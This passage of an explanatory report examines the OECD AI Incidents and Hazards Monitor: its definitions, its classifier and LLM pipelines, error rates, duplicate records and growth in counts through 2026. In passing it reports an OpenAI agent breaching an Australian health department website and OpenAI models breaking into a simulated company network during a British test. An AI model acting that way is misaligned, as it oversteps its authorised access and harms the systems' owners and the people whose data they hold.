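# The OECD AI Incidents Monitor: how many incidents it counts and how they break down

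## What the monitor counts and how its first version sorted the news, 2022 to October 2024

The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), formerly the AI Incidents Monitor, is a public database of events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused harm or plausibly could. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body based in Paris, publishes it on its AI policy site, OECD.AI. Software searches the world's news every day for such events and labels each one by industry, kind of harm and people affected. The OECD does not independently verify the articles behind the entries.

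In AIM, an event is a cluster of news articles about the same happening. A record is a database entry built from one or more events. Each record is either an incident (harm has occurred) or a hazard (harm could plausibly follow).

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its expert group on AI incidents started AIM and develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US philanthropy. Researchers at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana helped to design and build the system. Their paper on it, *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence* (roughly, "The occurrence of incidents in the use of artificial intelligence"; Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, 2024), also acknowledges money from Slovenia's digital ministry and its research agency. AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a monitoring service that collects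 articles and groups them into events. Marko Grobelnik, who co-chaired the OECD's expert group in 2023, was one of the researchers who introduced Event Registry in 2014.

### Why the OECD began with news reports

The OECD began working on AI incidents in 2020, according to *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023). In March 2022 it discussed a "Global AI Incident Tracker" in Singapore with a government agency and companies that included Google, Microsoft and several banks. That November its secretariat presented a concept note on a common way to report AI incidents. In January 2023 the OECD formed an expert group to develop both the reporting framework and the monitor. Tracking had begun by June 2023, according to the ALLAI press release *Catelijne Muller joins OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Incidents* (2023). The OECD (2023) published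 the stocktaking paper on 27 October and released a beta version of the monitor the same week. The database goes back to 2014.

Governments were then preparing to require incident reports, most visibly in the European Union's AI Act, and the OECD wanted a definition that jurisdictions could share before those requirements took effect. The definition was drafted in workshops and needed to be tested against real cases. News reports were the obvious source because, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page, many other incidents never become public. The OECD describes AIM as a "reality check" on the definition and the reporting framework.

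In its launch post, the OECD acknowledged that media-reported incidents are "only the tip of the iceberg". *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into any such database as a funnel, in which someone has to detect a harm, recognise AI as its cause, record it and disclose it before it can be included. A record in AIM is therefore evidence that a harm became news, but the lack of a record is only weak evidence that no harm occurred.

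To reduce the effect of editorial bias and disinformation, the first version took the details of each incident from the most reputable outlet that covered it and linked to the other articles. The OECD also planned to add submissions from the public, court judgments and decisions by supervisory authorities, which its overview still lists as future work.

### Incidents, hazards and four kinds of harm

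AIM went online before the OECD had agreed on what an AI incident was. The working definition of November 2022 covered harm to people, property or the environment, and infringements of human rights. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, published the fuller version in May 2024. An AI incident, as they define it, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

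- injury to people or harm to their health;
- disruption of the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, with the same four harms in view.

The categories cover more than their names suggest. Psychological harm falls under health. Hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation fall under rights, while financial losses and damage to a company's reputation fall under property. Harm to an election counts as disruption of critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections that way, and as harm to communities elsewhere. Intentional misuse counts as use, so both a fraudster's deepfake and a malfunctioning car qualify. Harm can also occur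 before deployment, for instance when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material.

For example, a March 2026 record on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) lists a series of crashes by Tesla and Waymo robotaxis in Austin as an incident, because they damaged property and injured at least one person. Another record from that month lists the delivery to the US Army of a Black Hawk helicopter that can fly autonomously as a hazard. AIM's stated reason is that autonomous military aircraft could credibly cause injury later, though nothing had gone wrong with this one.

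Near misses count as hazards too. An early draft treated them as a separate category: a self-driving car on sale with known defects was a hazard, the same car running through an intersection without hitting anyone was a near miss, and a collision was an incident. Perset and colleagues report that the experts dropped the near-miss category because they saw no objective way to decide how close an event had come to causing harm. The hazard category therefore includes both near misses and events that had only a remote chance of causing harm.

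Perset and Aranda define a serious AI incident as one that causes death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. They let each jurisdiction decide what counts as "serious."

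### From article to record

Before AIM switched to large language models in November 2024, it sorted the news with smaller machine-learning models trained only for that task. The OECD's methodological note *Event Registry data* describes how these smaller models worked.

The monitor drew on Event Registry's stream of English-language articles, more than 150,000 a day. (The launch post gives different figures, 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day.) Unlike entries in some databases, news stories have no separate fields for a subject, a relation and an object. The builders therefore looked for pairs of named things, called entities, and trained a model to judge whether a sentence connected the two through an AI incident.

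To show how the pipeline handled a sentence, the OECD uses one about a fatal crash. Tesla's Autopilot was driving a Model S that went through a T-junction without stopping and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Leon, who was 22.

1. Two programs identified the entities in it. One, spaCy, recognises names of people, companies, products and places. The other, Wikifier, links mentions in a text to Wikipedia concepts. Here the entities include Tesla, Model S, Autopilot and Naibel Leon.
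2. The software took the entities two at a time. Tesla and Autopilot make one candidate pair, Tesla and Model S another, and Autopilot and Naibel Leon a third.
3. For each pair, it inserted markers around the two names in the sentence and added the type of each entity, such as organisation or product.
4. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that converts text into numerical vectors, processed the marked sentence. The software joined the two vectors that stood for the opening markers of the two entities.
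5. A final layer turned the joined vector into probabilities, including the probability that this pair in this sentence represented an AI incident.

The model works on one sentence at a time and needs two entities in that sentence, so it can find much less in a story that spreads the system, the failure and the victim over several paragraphs or leaves them unnamed. The note does not discuss this limitation.

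The definition behind the training also differed from the one the OECD later adopted. The note describes an AI incident as an "unexpected or unintended event" that results in harm, potential harm or a departure from expected performance. Read literally, this excludes deliberate misuse, which the 2024 definition includes, and covers faults that threatened nobody. The note also uses a broad concept of AI, which includes a simple statistical credit score because people used to make that judgement.

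### The original labels

Once the classifier had found an incident, a second model labelled it. This model, a smaller relative of RoBERTa, had one shared text encoder and a separate output for each label. Its input was the sentence in which the incident appeared and the next two.

| Label | Possible values | Values per record | Published F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | death; serious non-fatal injury; non-physical harm (including very minor injury); hazard | one | 76% |
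| Harm type | physical; psychological; financial; reputational; public interest; human or fundamental rights; none or unknown | one | 57% |
| Affected stakeholders | consumers; workers; businesses; researchers; government; minorities; general public; unknown | several | 67% |
| Industry | agriculture; arts and recreation; business support services; construction and air conditioning; consumer products; consumer services; digital security; education; energy and utilities; environmental services; finance and insurance; food and beverages; government and defence; healthcare; IT infrastructure; logistics and retail; media and marketing; mobility and autonomous vehicles; real estate; robots and IT hardware; travel and hospitality | not stated | none published |
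| AI principle | safety; robustness and digital security; fairness; accountability; transparency and explainability; privacy and data governance; human rights; democracy and autonomy; wellbeing; sustainability | not stated | none published |

The AI principles are the values in the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, turned into ten labels.

"Hazard" was one of the severity levels in this scheme, so the severity model also separated harm that had happened from harm that might happen. Any early split of AIM's total into incidents and hazards therefore includes that model's errors.

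Allowing only one value for harm type fits the subject badly, because a deepfake of a private person can cause psychological harm, damage a reputation and violate rights at once. Perset and Aranda themselves write that one incident may involve several types. The list also had no environmental value, although the definition includes the environment. The live site may not always have followed the published rule, since a record from 2024 that Grobelnik and colleagues reproduce, about Microsoft's rising carbon emissions, has three harm types, one of them environmental.

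### How accurate the first version was

The OECD published three measures for each model. Precision (P) is the share of the model's hits that are correct. Recall (R) is the share of real cases that the model finds. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either of them is low.

The model's published scores for detecting incidents were 89% precision, 90% recall and an F1 score of 90%. The test was small and unlike the news. It contained 245 incidents and 94 non-incidents, which the builders had chosen to resemble incidents. Recall of 90% means the model found about 220 of the incidents, and precision of 89% then implies about 27 false alarms, or 29% of the non-incidents. Precision was still high because incidents made up nearly three quarters of the test, though they are rare in real news.

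Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 AI-related events reach the classifier and 10 of them are incidents. With recall of 90%, it finds 9. Most AI news looks nothing like an incident, so suppose also that it wrongly flags only 2% of the other 990, a far lower rate than on the hard test examples. That still adds about 20 false alarms to the 9 correct hits, and precision falls from 89% to 31%. Precision would stay at 89% only if the classifier wrongly flagged no more than about one in 900 non-incidents.

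The assumption of 10 in 1,000 has some support in the OECD's figures for the later pipeline, which are about 1,000 AI events a day and around 10 resulting incidents or hazards, although the same page elsewhere gives a daily average of 30. At 30 in 1,000, precision in the illustration would be 58%. The 2% is a guess, and the note reports no test on a random sample of live news that could replace it. The true share of false records in the first version is therefore unknown, but the published 89% is a poor guide to it.

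Even the paper by the monitor's builders includes doubtful records. To demonstrate a search for generative AI, Grobelnik and colleagues cite an entry about Apple developing an "AI personality" to replace its assistant Siri, a product plan with no evident harm. A search for Slovenia returned the record on Microsoft's emissions because one article remarked that the company used more electricity than Slovenia. Grobelnik and colleagues suggest comparing independent sources and adding manual checks to verify incidents in future.

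The harm-type score of 57% is the weakest of the published results. Each record could have only one harm type, and the OECD pooled all the types when it calculated the score, so precision, recall and F1 all equal the share of records labelled correctly. The model gave the wrong harm type to 43 of every 100 incidents in the test. The test covered only genuine incidents, not the false alarms, which also received labels.

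Errors on this scale can distort the proportions in a chart. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 incidents are truly psychological and 100 are financial, and that the model mislabels 43% of each type, spreading the errors evenly across the six other values. The chart would then show about 271 psychological incidents and 122 financial ones. The ratio would fall from four to one to just over two to one, and more than half of the incidents labeled financial would belong to other types. Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly, and the OECD did not publish which types the model confused, so nobody can correct the early charts. A very large gap between two harm types in a chart from this period probably reflects a real difference in the coverage, but the exact percentages and the order of similarly sized types are unreliable.

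## Language models take over the sorting, and a common reporting form appears, November 2024 to 2026

Since November 2024, AIM has used general-purpose large language models from OpenAI. These models follow instructions in ordinary language, so they can apply the OECD's written definitions of incident and hazard without a training set of labelled sentences. They can also process a whole article instead of one sentence at a time.

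### The five steps

The OECD describes the pipeline as follows.

1. Software retrieves from Event Registry the events that carry AI-related tags, such as machine learning, generative AI, self-driving car or facial recognition.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small model, processes Event Registry's summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to any incident or hazard. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the remainder into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
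3. The models classify every article in the event in the same way, using the article's content instead of the summary. The most common label among the articles becomes the event's label. If GPT-4o has called an event an incident but two of its three articles come out as hazards, the event becomes a hazard. If no article comes out as either, AIM drops the event.
4. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and the labels from three articles by different outlets. The software chooses the articles by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
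5. The software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini judges whether any of them describes the same incident or hazard. If none does, AIM creates a new record.

OpenAI released o3-mini only in January 2025, so another model must have written the labels and merged the records in the first months.

Only events that Event Registry tags as AI-related enter the pipeline, and only those that GPT-4o mini keeps reach GPT-4o. Later checks can remove or relabel an event, but they cannot restore one that was missed or discarded earlier. If each of the two models kept 95% of the genuine cases it received, about 90% of the genuine cases that reached GPT-4o mini would pass both.

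False alarms are harder to estimate. Suppose that 990 of a day's 1,000 events are unrelated and that each model would wrongly pass 10% of the unrelated events it was shown. About 10 false alarms get through if the two models make their mistakes independently, and 99 if GPT-4o repeats every mistake GPT-4o mini makes. The real figure is probably in between, because both models come from the same company and work from the same summary. Checking the full articles is a more independent test, though an event with only one article has no majority to correct a mistake.

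### Four days to collect the coverage

The pipeline runs daily on events that are one to four days old, and AIM adds new articles about each event to its existing record. The OECD chose the four-day window to catch the peak of coverage, and warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

An article published long after an incident usually reports something new, such as a lawsuit, a verdict or the end of an investigation, and Event Registry treats that as a new event. The article still describes the original harm, so the models can reasonably classify it as an incident. Only the final comparison of summaries can then link it to the older record.

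That comparison relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, cosine similarity is *a·b* / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A summary about a new regulator may not be very close to one about the break-in that prompted its creation. If the break-in record is not among the ten nearest, o3-mini never receives it.

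Some AIM records begin with this kind of follow-up. On the OECD's listing of 12 November 2026, a record dated 10 November reports that Australia will create an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June. According to the model's explanation, the record is an incident because of the breach, and the regulatory plans are secondary. An April 2026 record on the OECD's listing covers the end of a US investigation into Tesla's Summon feature, which moves a car without a driver. The regulator had found minor collisions, and this record is also classified as an incident.

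Duplicates also occur within the four days. The OECD's listing of 6 October 2026 has two records, dated 3 and 4 October, about a manipulated video of the Indian actress Janhvi Kapoor, made from the same film song. It also has three overlapping records from 3 October about AI-assisted attacks on South Korean financial firms, two of which mention a leak of data on 146 people who arrange housing loans. Late coverage cannot explain these duplicates, so the merging step must have missed them.

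AIM generates a record's summary and labels when it adds the record, so they may not reflect facts that emerge later, such as a higher death toll.

### No published accuracy figures

The OECD published test scores for the first version, but its method page gives none for the language-model version. The newer models may well be better at sorting, but nobody outside the OECD can tell by how much, or whether the improvement is the same for incidents, hazards and each label.

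Since 2025 or earlier, AIM has published a short model-written explanation of why each record counts as an incident or a hazard, which makes some errors easy to find. According to the summary of a record dated 2 May 2026, a targeting error by an AI-enabled system reportedly killed more than 160 civilians in Iran. AIM lists death among the record's harm types but classifies the record as a hazard. The explanation covers only a contract for software that detects underwater mines, and gives the lack of any harm so far as the reason. Probably the classification came from an article about the contract, while o3-mini drew the summary from several articles.

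AIM also sometimes mistakes hazards for incidents. In October 2026 it classified a North Korean missile test as an incident, listing "the threat of injury" as harm in its explanation. Under the OECD's definitions, an event that only threatens injury is a hazard.

Similar cases can also receive different labels. Two records dated 2 May 2026 describe school students who made fake sexual or "sensitive" images of classmates, one in Taiwan and one in Vietnam. AIM labels the software "no-action autonomy" in the Taiwanese case and "low-action autonomy" in the Vietnamese case, but neither summary explains the difference. These examples can't be used to estimate an error rate because they come from a few dozen recent records, not a random sample.

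### What changed in the labels and classes

The OECD has changed AIM without updating its account of the method. Its method page had the same text on 26 September 2025 and 2 December 2026, including a statement that the OECD is "currently" relabelling records from before November 2024 with the new method. The page doesn't give a completion date or the share of records already relabelled, so an older record may carry labels from either system.

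The labels are now more detailed. A record can have several harm types, whereas the published rule for the first version allowed only one. The types include environmental harm, and physical harm has separate values for death and injury. The affected stakeholders include children, women and civil society. Many records also state the business function involved, the AI system's task and how much the system could do without a human.

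Severity went the other way. By April 2026 the original four levels had given way to two, "AI incident" and "AI hazard", and by mid-September the severity field had disappeared from the listing. The public listings narrow down the dates:

| Listing in 2026 | Severity field | "Beneficial Use" in the explanations of the newest records |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | yes | no |
| 3 May | yes | no |
| 25 May | yes | no |
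| 14 July | yes | yes |
| 15 September | no | yes |
| 6 October | no | yes |
| 12 November | no | yes |

A record dated 1 December on the OECD's listing has no severity field either. Readers must now work out from the explanation whether a record is an incident or a hazard. They can still identify deaths from the harm type, but they have no graded measure of how serious an incident was.

The new "Beneficial Use" class concerns a different problem, which is that AIM has labelled some beneficial uses of AI as incidents. In April 2026 AIM recorded that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had used Ghost Murmur, a system that detects heartbeats at a distance, to find and rescue a pilot shot down in Iran, and labelled this an incident. According to the model's explanation on the OECD's listing, the system had prevented harm to the pilot, and this "qualifies as injury or harm to a person".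 The same listing has a record about AVCI, a system that Istanbul police used to analyse encrypted messages and arrest 325 drug suspects. AIM labelled that an incident too, on the grounds that the arrests reduced harm to communities.

The OECD's definition of an incident requires an AI system to have led to harm. Police analysis of private messages might violate rights, but the explanation for AVCI did not rely on that. AIM made the same mistake in early May, when it labelled wildfire-detection cameras in the western United States an incident because they helped firefighters respond sooner. The OECD's listing shows that it did so again later that month with a Brazilian system that warned motorcyclists about risky riding and reduced accidents.

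None of these four records lists a harm type or an affected stakeholder. The classifier classified each one as an incident, but the labelling model apparently detected no harm to enter. An incident with an empty harm field is therefore worth checking before anyone counts it.

By 14 July, the explanations for classifications had begun to rule out a class called "Beneficial Use". One on the OECD's listing, about the German weapons company Helsing, describes the class as AI that counters external harm without introducing new harm. Explanations in the OECD's September listing also use the term, and one from November describes it as AI that prevents external harm. The CIA rescue and the wildfire cameras would fit this class. The OECD probably added it to keep such cases from being counted as incidents, but its method page does not mention the class. None of the first 15 or so records on each of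 the September, October and November listings counts as an incident merely because AI prevented harm. This small sample is consistent with a correction.

The explanations also include a class called "Complementary Information", for updates on past incidents and responses to them. It was in use by April 2026, but the method page still lists only incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models therefore seem to use five classes, two of which are missing from that page.

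### A common form for reporting incidents

News articles rarely contain everything an investigator would want to know, so the OECD developed a common framework for reports from people with direct knowledge of an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets it out in full. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that works with the OECD, approved the framework in December 2024. The framework defines what a report should contain, but each country decides whether reporting is compulsory and what happens after a report is made.

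Its authors began with four existing systems:

- the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, with 37 criteria;
- the AI Incident Database (AIID), a separate collection whose entries human editors review, and which uses one taxonomy of 70 criteria and another of 18;
- the OECD's portal on product recalls, with 16 criteria;
- AIM itself, with 27.

They compiled 88 candidate criteria from the four systems and kept 29. Ten qualified because they appeared in at least three of the systems. The other 19 added information that the ten did not cover. The OECD says feedback from policymakers and AI experts also guided the choice.

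| Dimension | Candidates | Kept | Examples of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | title, country, name of the system |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | severity, harm type |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | affected stakeholders, AI principles |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | industry, business function |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | link to the training data |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | link to the model, usage rights |
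| Task and output | 5 | 2 | task, level of autonomy |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | action taken, steps to reproduce the incident |

Technical criteria were cut the most, with only four of the 25 candidates about data and models remaining. This makes the form practical for victims and journalists, who could not answer most of those questions. However, a completed form may contain little about why a system failed. Perset and colleagues accept that authorities may need further guidelines to obtain details about causes from people with privileged access.

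Only seven criteria are mandatory: the title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and harm type. The date, the country, the system's name and the organisation behind it are optional. A valid report could therefore describe a harm without identifying the system, which would make it hard to match with other reports of the same fault. Anyone who builds a reporting system on the framework can make more criteria mandatory.

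The question about how AI relates to the incident has six main answers, and a submitter can choose more than one: the system caused the harm directly, it contributed to the harm, it failed to act when it should have, people relied on it too much or misused it, someone made an error in building or operating it, or it worked as intended but broke the law.

### The form applied to a real case

In November 2026 AIM recorded a privacy breach at South Korea's Public Procurement Service. An employee had uploaded photographs of committee members to ChatGPT. The record on the OECD's listing contains enough to complete most of the mandatory part of the form:

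| Mandatory criterion | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Photos of 189 evaluation committee members uploaded to ChatGPT |
| Description | While developing and testing an AI system, an employee uploaded facial photographs of 189 people. No other personal data leaked. The authorities notified those affected and took steps to prevent a recurrence. |
| Relation of AI to the incident | Human error: a user gave the system improper input |
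| Submitter | Blank in a record built from news; the Procurement Service if it filed the report itself |
| Supporting material | The news articles behind the record |
| Severity | Incident |
| Harm type | Human or fundamental rights |

Two of these entries require judgement. The form's severity scale runs from hazard and serious hazard to incident, serious incident and disaster, and a privacy regulator might consider the exposure of 189 faces a serious incident. Choosing "human error" assumes that the employee did not know the upload was improper. If the employee knew, intentional misuse would be the better answer. AIM's summary doesn't include enough information to settle that question, but the Procurement Service could.

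The same division applies to the rest of the form. Perset and colleagues do not sort their 29 criteria by source, but AIM's listings suggest roughly this grouping:

| Likely source | Criteria |
|---|---|
| AIM already takes it from the news | title; description; supporting material; country; harm type; affected stakeholders; AI principles; industry; business function; task; autonomy level |
| The news often has it, but AIM's current listing has no dedicated field, or an unreliable one | relation of AI to the incident; date of first occurrence; name and version of the system; developer or deployer; severity; amount of harm; wrongful use; effect on human rights; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment; usage rights; action taken |
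| Usually the operator or developer | role of the training data; role of the model; interaction of several AI systems; steps to reproduce the incident |
| Only the person who submits the report | submitter information; any additional information |

The date belongs in the second group because AIM tends to date a record by the news coverage rather than the event. A record dated 6 April 2026, for example, concerns ChatGPT's alleged role in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025.

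News reports are least dependable about causes. When an AI-enabled combat drone crashed during a test in California in April 2026, AIM's explanation attributed the crash to a malfunction "of the AI system or its integration", although the investigation had just begun. General Atomics, which built the drone, or the US Air Force would have the flight data needed to determine whether the AI was at fault.

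### Plans for reports, court rulings and regulators' decisions

The OECD plans to accept public submissions to AIM, which would follow the common form, and people could also add details to existing records. Perset and colleagues expected this to test the form in practice and make AIM's data more representative. They also wanted AIM to label news-based records with the form's criteria. AIM partly does this, using the form's categories for business function, task and autonomy, but it has moved further from the form on severity, which the form makes mandatory.

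AIM does not yet take open submissions. On 2 December 2026 the OECD still described the process as "currently being developed", as it had in September 2025. The OECD also still plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. For now, these enter AIM only when the press covers them, as with an Oklahoma judge's ruling in October 2026 against warrantless police searches of licence-plate data.

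If AIM took submissions, someone would have to check that each reported event happened, protect confidential information and identify multiple reports of the same case. Perset and colleagues suggest that AIM could learn from how the AIID vets its submissions.

They also encourage national authorities to try the form, but neither they nor the OECD's method page names a government that uses it. Australia's planned regulator is one possible user, since it will require companies to report incidents quickly, but AIM's record of the announcement of the regulator does not mention the form.

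## How the counts grew from 2022 to November 2026

AIM grew by about 22 records a day between April and November 2026, roughly twice its average pace in 2025 and seven times its pace in 2022. Changes to the monitor may explain part of that growth. The rest could reflect more harm, more news coverage of AI, or both.

### The figures in order

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) analyses AIM's records by theme. According to a press summary of the study, the monitor recorded an average of 92 incidents and hazards a month in 2022 and 324 in 2025, a 3.5-fold increase, or about 52% a year. The OECD's abstract contains no counts, but the 2025 average is about 11 a day, which is consistent with the "around 10" a day that the OECD's method page gave in September 2025.

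Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI by a Stanford University institute, extends the series to January 2026, when AIM recorded a new peak of 435 incidents. The six-month average was 326. Stanford HAI queried only incidents, so neither number includes hazards.

For the rest of 2026, the best evidence is the running total on AIM's front page, which the OECD reported as 14,245 on 9 April. Subtracting each total from the next shows how much the count grew between the two dates.

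| Period | Published figure | What it counts | Per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 92 a month | incidents and hazards | 3 | press summary of the OECD study |
| 2025 | 324 a month | incidents and hazards | 11 | press summary of the OECD study |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | 326 a month | incidents | 11 | Stanford HAI |
| January 2026 | 435 | incidents | 14 | Stanford HAI |
| 21 March to 9 April 2026 | total up from 14,030 to 14,245 | incidents and hazards | 11 | OECD |
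| 9 April to 15 September | total up to 17,629 | incidents and hazards | 21 | OECD |
| 15 September to 12 November | total up to 18,935 | incidents and hazards | 23 | OECD |
| 12 to 19 November | total up to 19,201 | incidents and hazards | 38 | OECD |
| 19 to 28 November | total up to 19,438 | incidents and hazards | 26 | OECD |

From 9 April to 28 November, the total rose by 5,193 in 233 days, or 22.3 a day. At the 2025 average, it would have risen by about 2,480. The jump in mid-November is partly due to timing. The newest records were two days old on the 12 November page but only one day old on the 19 November page, so the increase covers eight days of news rather than seven, and the pace was nearer 33 a day.

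The March total comes from a copy of the page that a search engine indexed around 21 March. The copy may be older, which would put the early spring pace below 11 a day. Either way, growth seems to have sped up after 9 April.

The size of the increase depends on the baseline. Stanford HAI's average of 326 a month leaves out hazards, which made up 5 of the 16 newest records on the April page. If hazards were equally common in the preceding months, AIM was already adding about 15 records a day around the turn of the year, and the later pace was about 45% higher, not double. The slow growth in March and April supports the lower baseline, so "roughly double" is a reasonable but imprecise estimate.

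### What could inflate the increase

The monitor switched to language models in November 2024, during the 3.5-fold rise from 2022 to 2025. Nobody can tell how much of the rise comes from the switch without an accuracy test of both versions of the monitor on the same articles.

Relabelling older records could also change the running total, which is a net figure. The total would fall if the OECD deleted old false alarms and rise if it split old records or added events that the first version missed. The OECD describes the work only as annotating records it already holds, which should not add any new ones.

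The dates on the newest records also suggest that much of the 2026 growth is new material. At least 17 records on the 19 November page are dated 18 November, and at least 17 on the OECD's 2 December page are dated 1 December. Relabelled records from earlier years can't explain those numbers, although both days fell midweek, when there is probably more news than at weekends.

The "Beneficial Use" and "Complementary Information" classes should have slowed the count, since both keep events out of it. But the OECD may have made other changes too. In April the front page described AIM as an "automated monitor of incidents and hazards from public sources". By September it called AIM an "automated media discourse monitor" and credited Microsoft Azure with the data processing. The faster growth began at some point in those five months. A different model, or looser instructions for recognising hazards,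 could cause such a jump.

The hazard count is especially sensitive to such changes because a public statement alone can be recorded as a hazard. The 28 November page includes a bank's forecast that AI could displace 24 million jobs, a German regulator's warning about cyberattacks and a speech by the Pope on military AI. Hazards made up 10 of the 17 newest classified records on that page, up from 6 of 16 on the page from nine days earlier, but these samples are too small to show that the share of hazards has grown overall.

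The method page gives two daily figures, 10 and 30, but both date from September 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the current pace. The OECD does not explain why they differ. About 30 events a day may qualify, with merging reducing them to about 10 records.

### One exam scandal, five records

Duplicates inflate the total too, although it is not always clear what counts as one. The 19 November page has five records about AI-assisted cheating in South Korean exams, all dated 18 November:

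- The top scorer in the tax accountant exam confessed to using AI, and police set up a task force (incident).
- Sellers advertised cheating devices and services on Chinese-language Telegram channels, which had facilitated fraud in the tax accountant exam (incident).
- Since 2024 at least nine people had used tools such as ChatGPT to cheat in national qualification exams (incident).
- Anonymous, unverified posts described cheating in the labour attorney exam (hazard).
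- The government announced stricter checks for the college entrance exam (hazard).

The first two overlap, and the last is mainly a government response, which arguably belongs under "Complementary Information". A researcher could merge all five into one record for the whole scandal, but recording every known case of cheating would take at least nine records for the qualification exams alone. AIM uses a language model to group articles, so the number of records can depend on the angle of each article.

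AIM also had a record of the same story dated 9 November, about pupils who cheated with smart glasses, and it added another dated 26 November, about language exams. That makes seven records in 18 days.

The opposite error also occurs, where one record combines separate events. One record on the 28 November page covers more than 1,000 data breaches in South Korea. Another, on the 2 December page, combines real attacks on the Canadian government with a British test in which OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. The Canadian attacks also have their own record.

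Duplicates distort the growth rate only if their share of records changes. If one record in ten was a duplicate in both 2025 and 2026, the pace would still have doubled. For duplicates alone to explain the doubling, they would have to make up about half of the new records. Among about 85 of the newest records on the five pages from September to December, only about six repeat another record on the same page, even if all five Korean records count as one. This check misses new records that repeat much older ones, and it can't rule out a gradual increase in duplicates. An increase is plausible because, as the database fills with near-identical deepfake and fraud cases, the true match is more likely to fall outside the ten summaries that AIM checks.

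### A smaller database grew at a similar rate

The AI Incident Database (AIID) provides a partial check on AIM's growth. According to Stanford HAI, AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. Booth (2026) reports in *TIME* year-on-year growth of 50% from 2022 to 2024. If that rate applied in both years, AIID recorded about 104 incidents in 2022, and its annual count grew 3.5-fold by 2025, the same as AIM's.

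AIM switched to language models in November 2024 and AIID did not, so the similar growth in their counts makes it less likely that AIM's rise up to 2025 came mainly from the switch. The comparison does not cover the acceleration in 2026, because there is no comparable AIID figure for that year.

AIID's counts can't show whether harm or coverage grew either, since they also draw heavily on media reports. They also depend on how much time its editors have. In a roundup, the AI Incident Database (2026) warns that clusters of incidents "partly reflect what was researched and processed". For example, after seeing reports about manipulated media around Kosovo's election, an editor searched local coverage and worked backwards, which produced a concentration of Kosovan cases. Past years' totals also change as editors add older incidents.

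In September 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database (AIID), *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, featured incident number 1,697, while AIM had 17,629 records. AIM includes hazards, such as forecasts and warnings, and adds entries without an editor's approval, so the tenfold gap does not measure how many incidents AIID misses. Stanford HAI still uses AIID as its main source because it considers AIID's records more reliable and stable.

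### Incidents as a share of AI news

In January 2026 the monitor's developers described incidents' share of AI news as stable. According to every copy of AIM's front page from April to December 2026, incidents are getting more attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". Both descriptions mean that news about AI grew at least as fast as AIM's records.

The share is the number of records divided by the number of AI-related news events. Records rose 3.5-fold, so if the share stayed the same, the number of events also rose 3.5-fold. If the share fell by a fifth, the number of events rose 4.4-fold (3.5 ÷ 0.8), and if the share halved, it rose sevenfold.

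The sentence on the front page may no longer have been true in late 2026. The OECD's method page gives a figure of about 1,000 AI events a day, and 10.7 records a day would be about 1.1% of that. At 22.3 records a day, the share is still 1.1% only if AIM now processes about 2,100 events a day. If it still processes about 1,000, the share has doubled. Either the figure on the method page or the sentence on the front page must be out of date.

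Even an accurate share could not separate growing harm from growing coverage. In this invented example, harm increases 3.5-fold in one case and stays constant in the other:

| | At the start | Later, if harm grows | Later, if coverage grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 3,500 | 1,000 |
| Portion that becomes AIM records | 10% | 10% | 35% |
| AIM records | 100 | 350 | 350 |
| All AI news events | 10,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
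| Records as a share of AI news | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the first case, people use AI more, so accidents, abuses and AI news of every kind all increase. In the second, editors become more interested in AI and report harms they would once have ignored. AIM's figures are the same in both cases. A falling share is no more informative, because a boom in articles about AI companies' share prices or new products would lower it even if AI caused just as much harm as before.

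Stanford HAI reports a survey of business leaders, conducted with the consultancy McKinsey, in which the same share of organisations, 8%, reported AI incidents in 2024 and in 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. Because the survey doesn't rely on news coverage, it gives some support to the view that harm is growing, at least within affected companies. But companies may also have become better at noticing incidents, and the survey excludes China and harms to people outside the organisations surveyed.

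### Dividing by use instead

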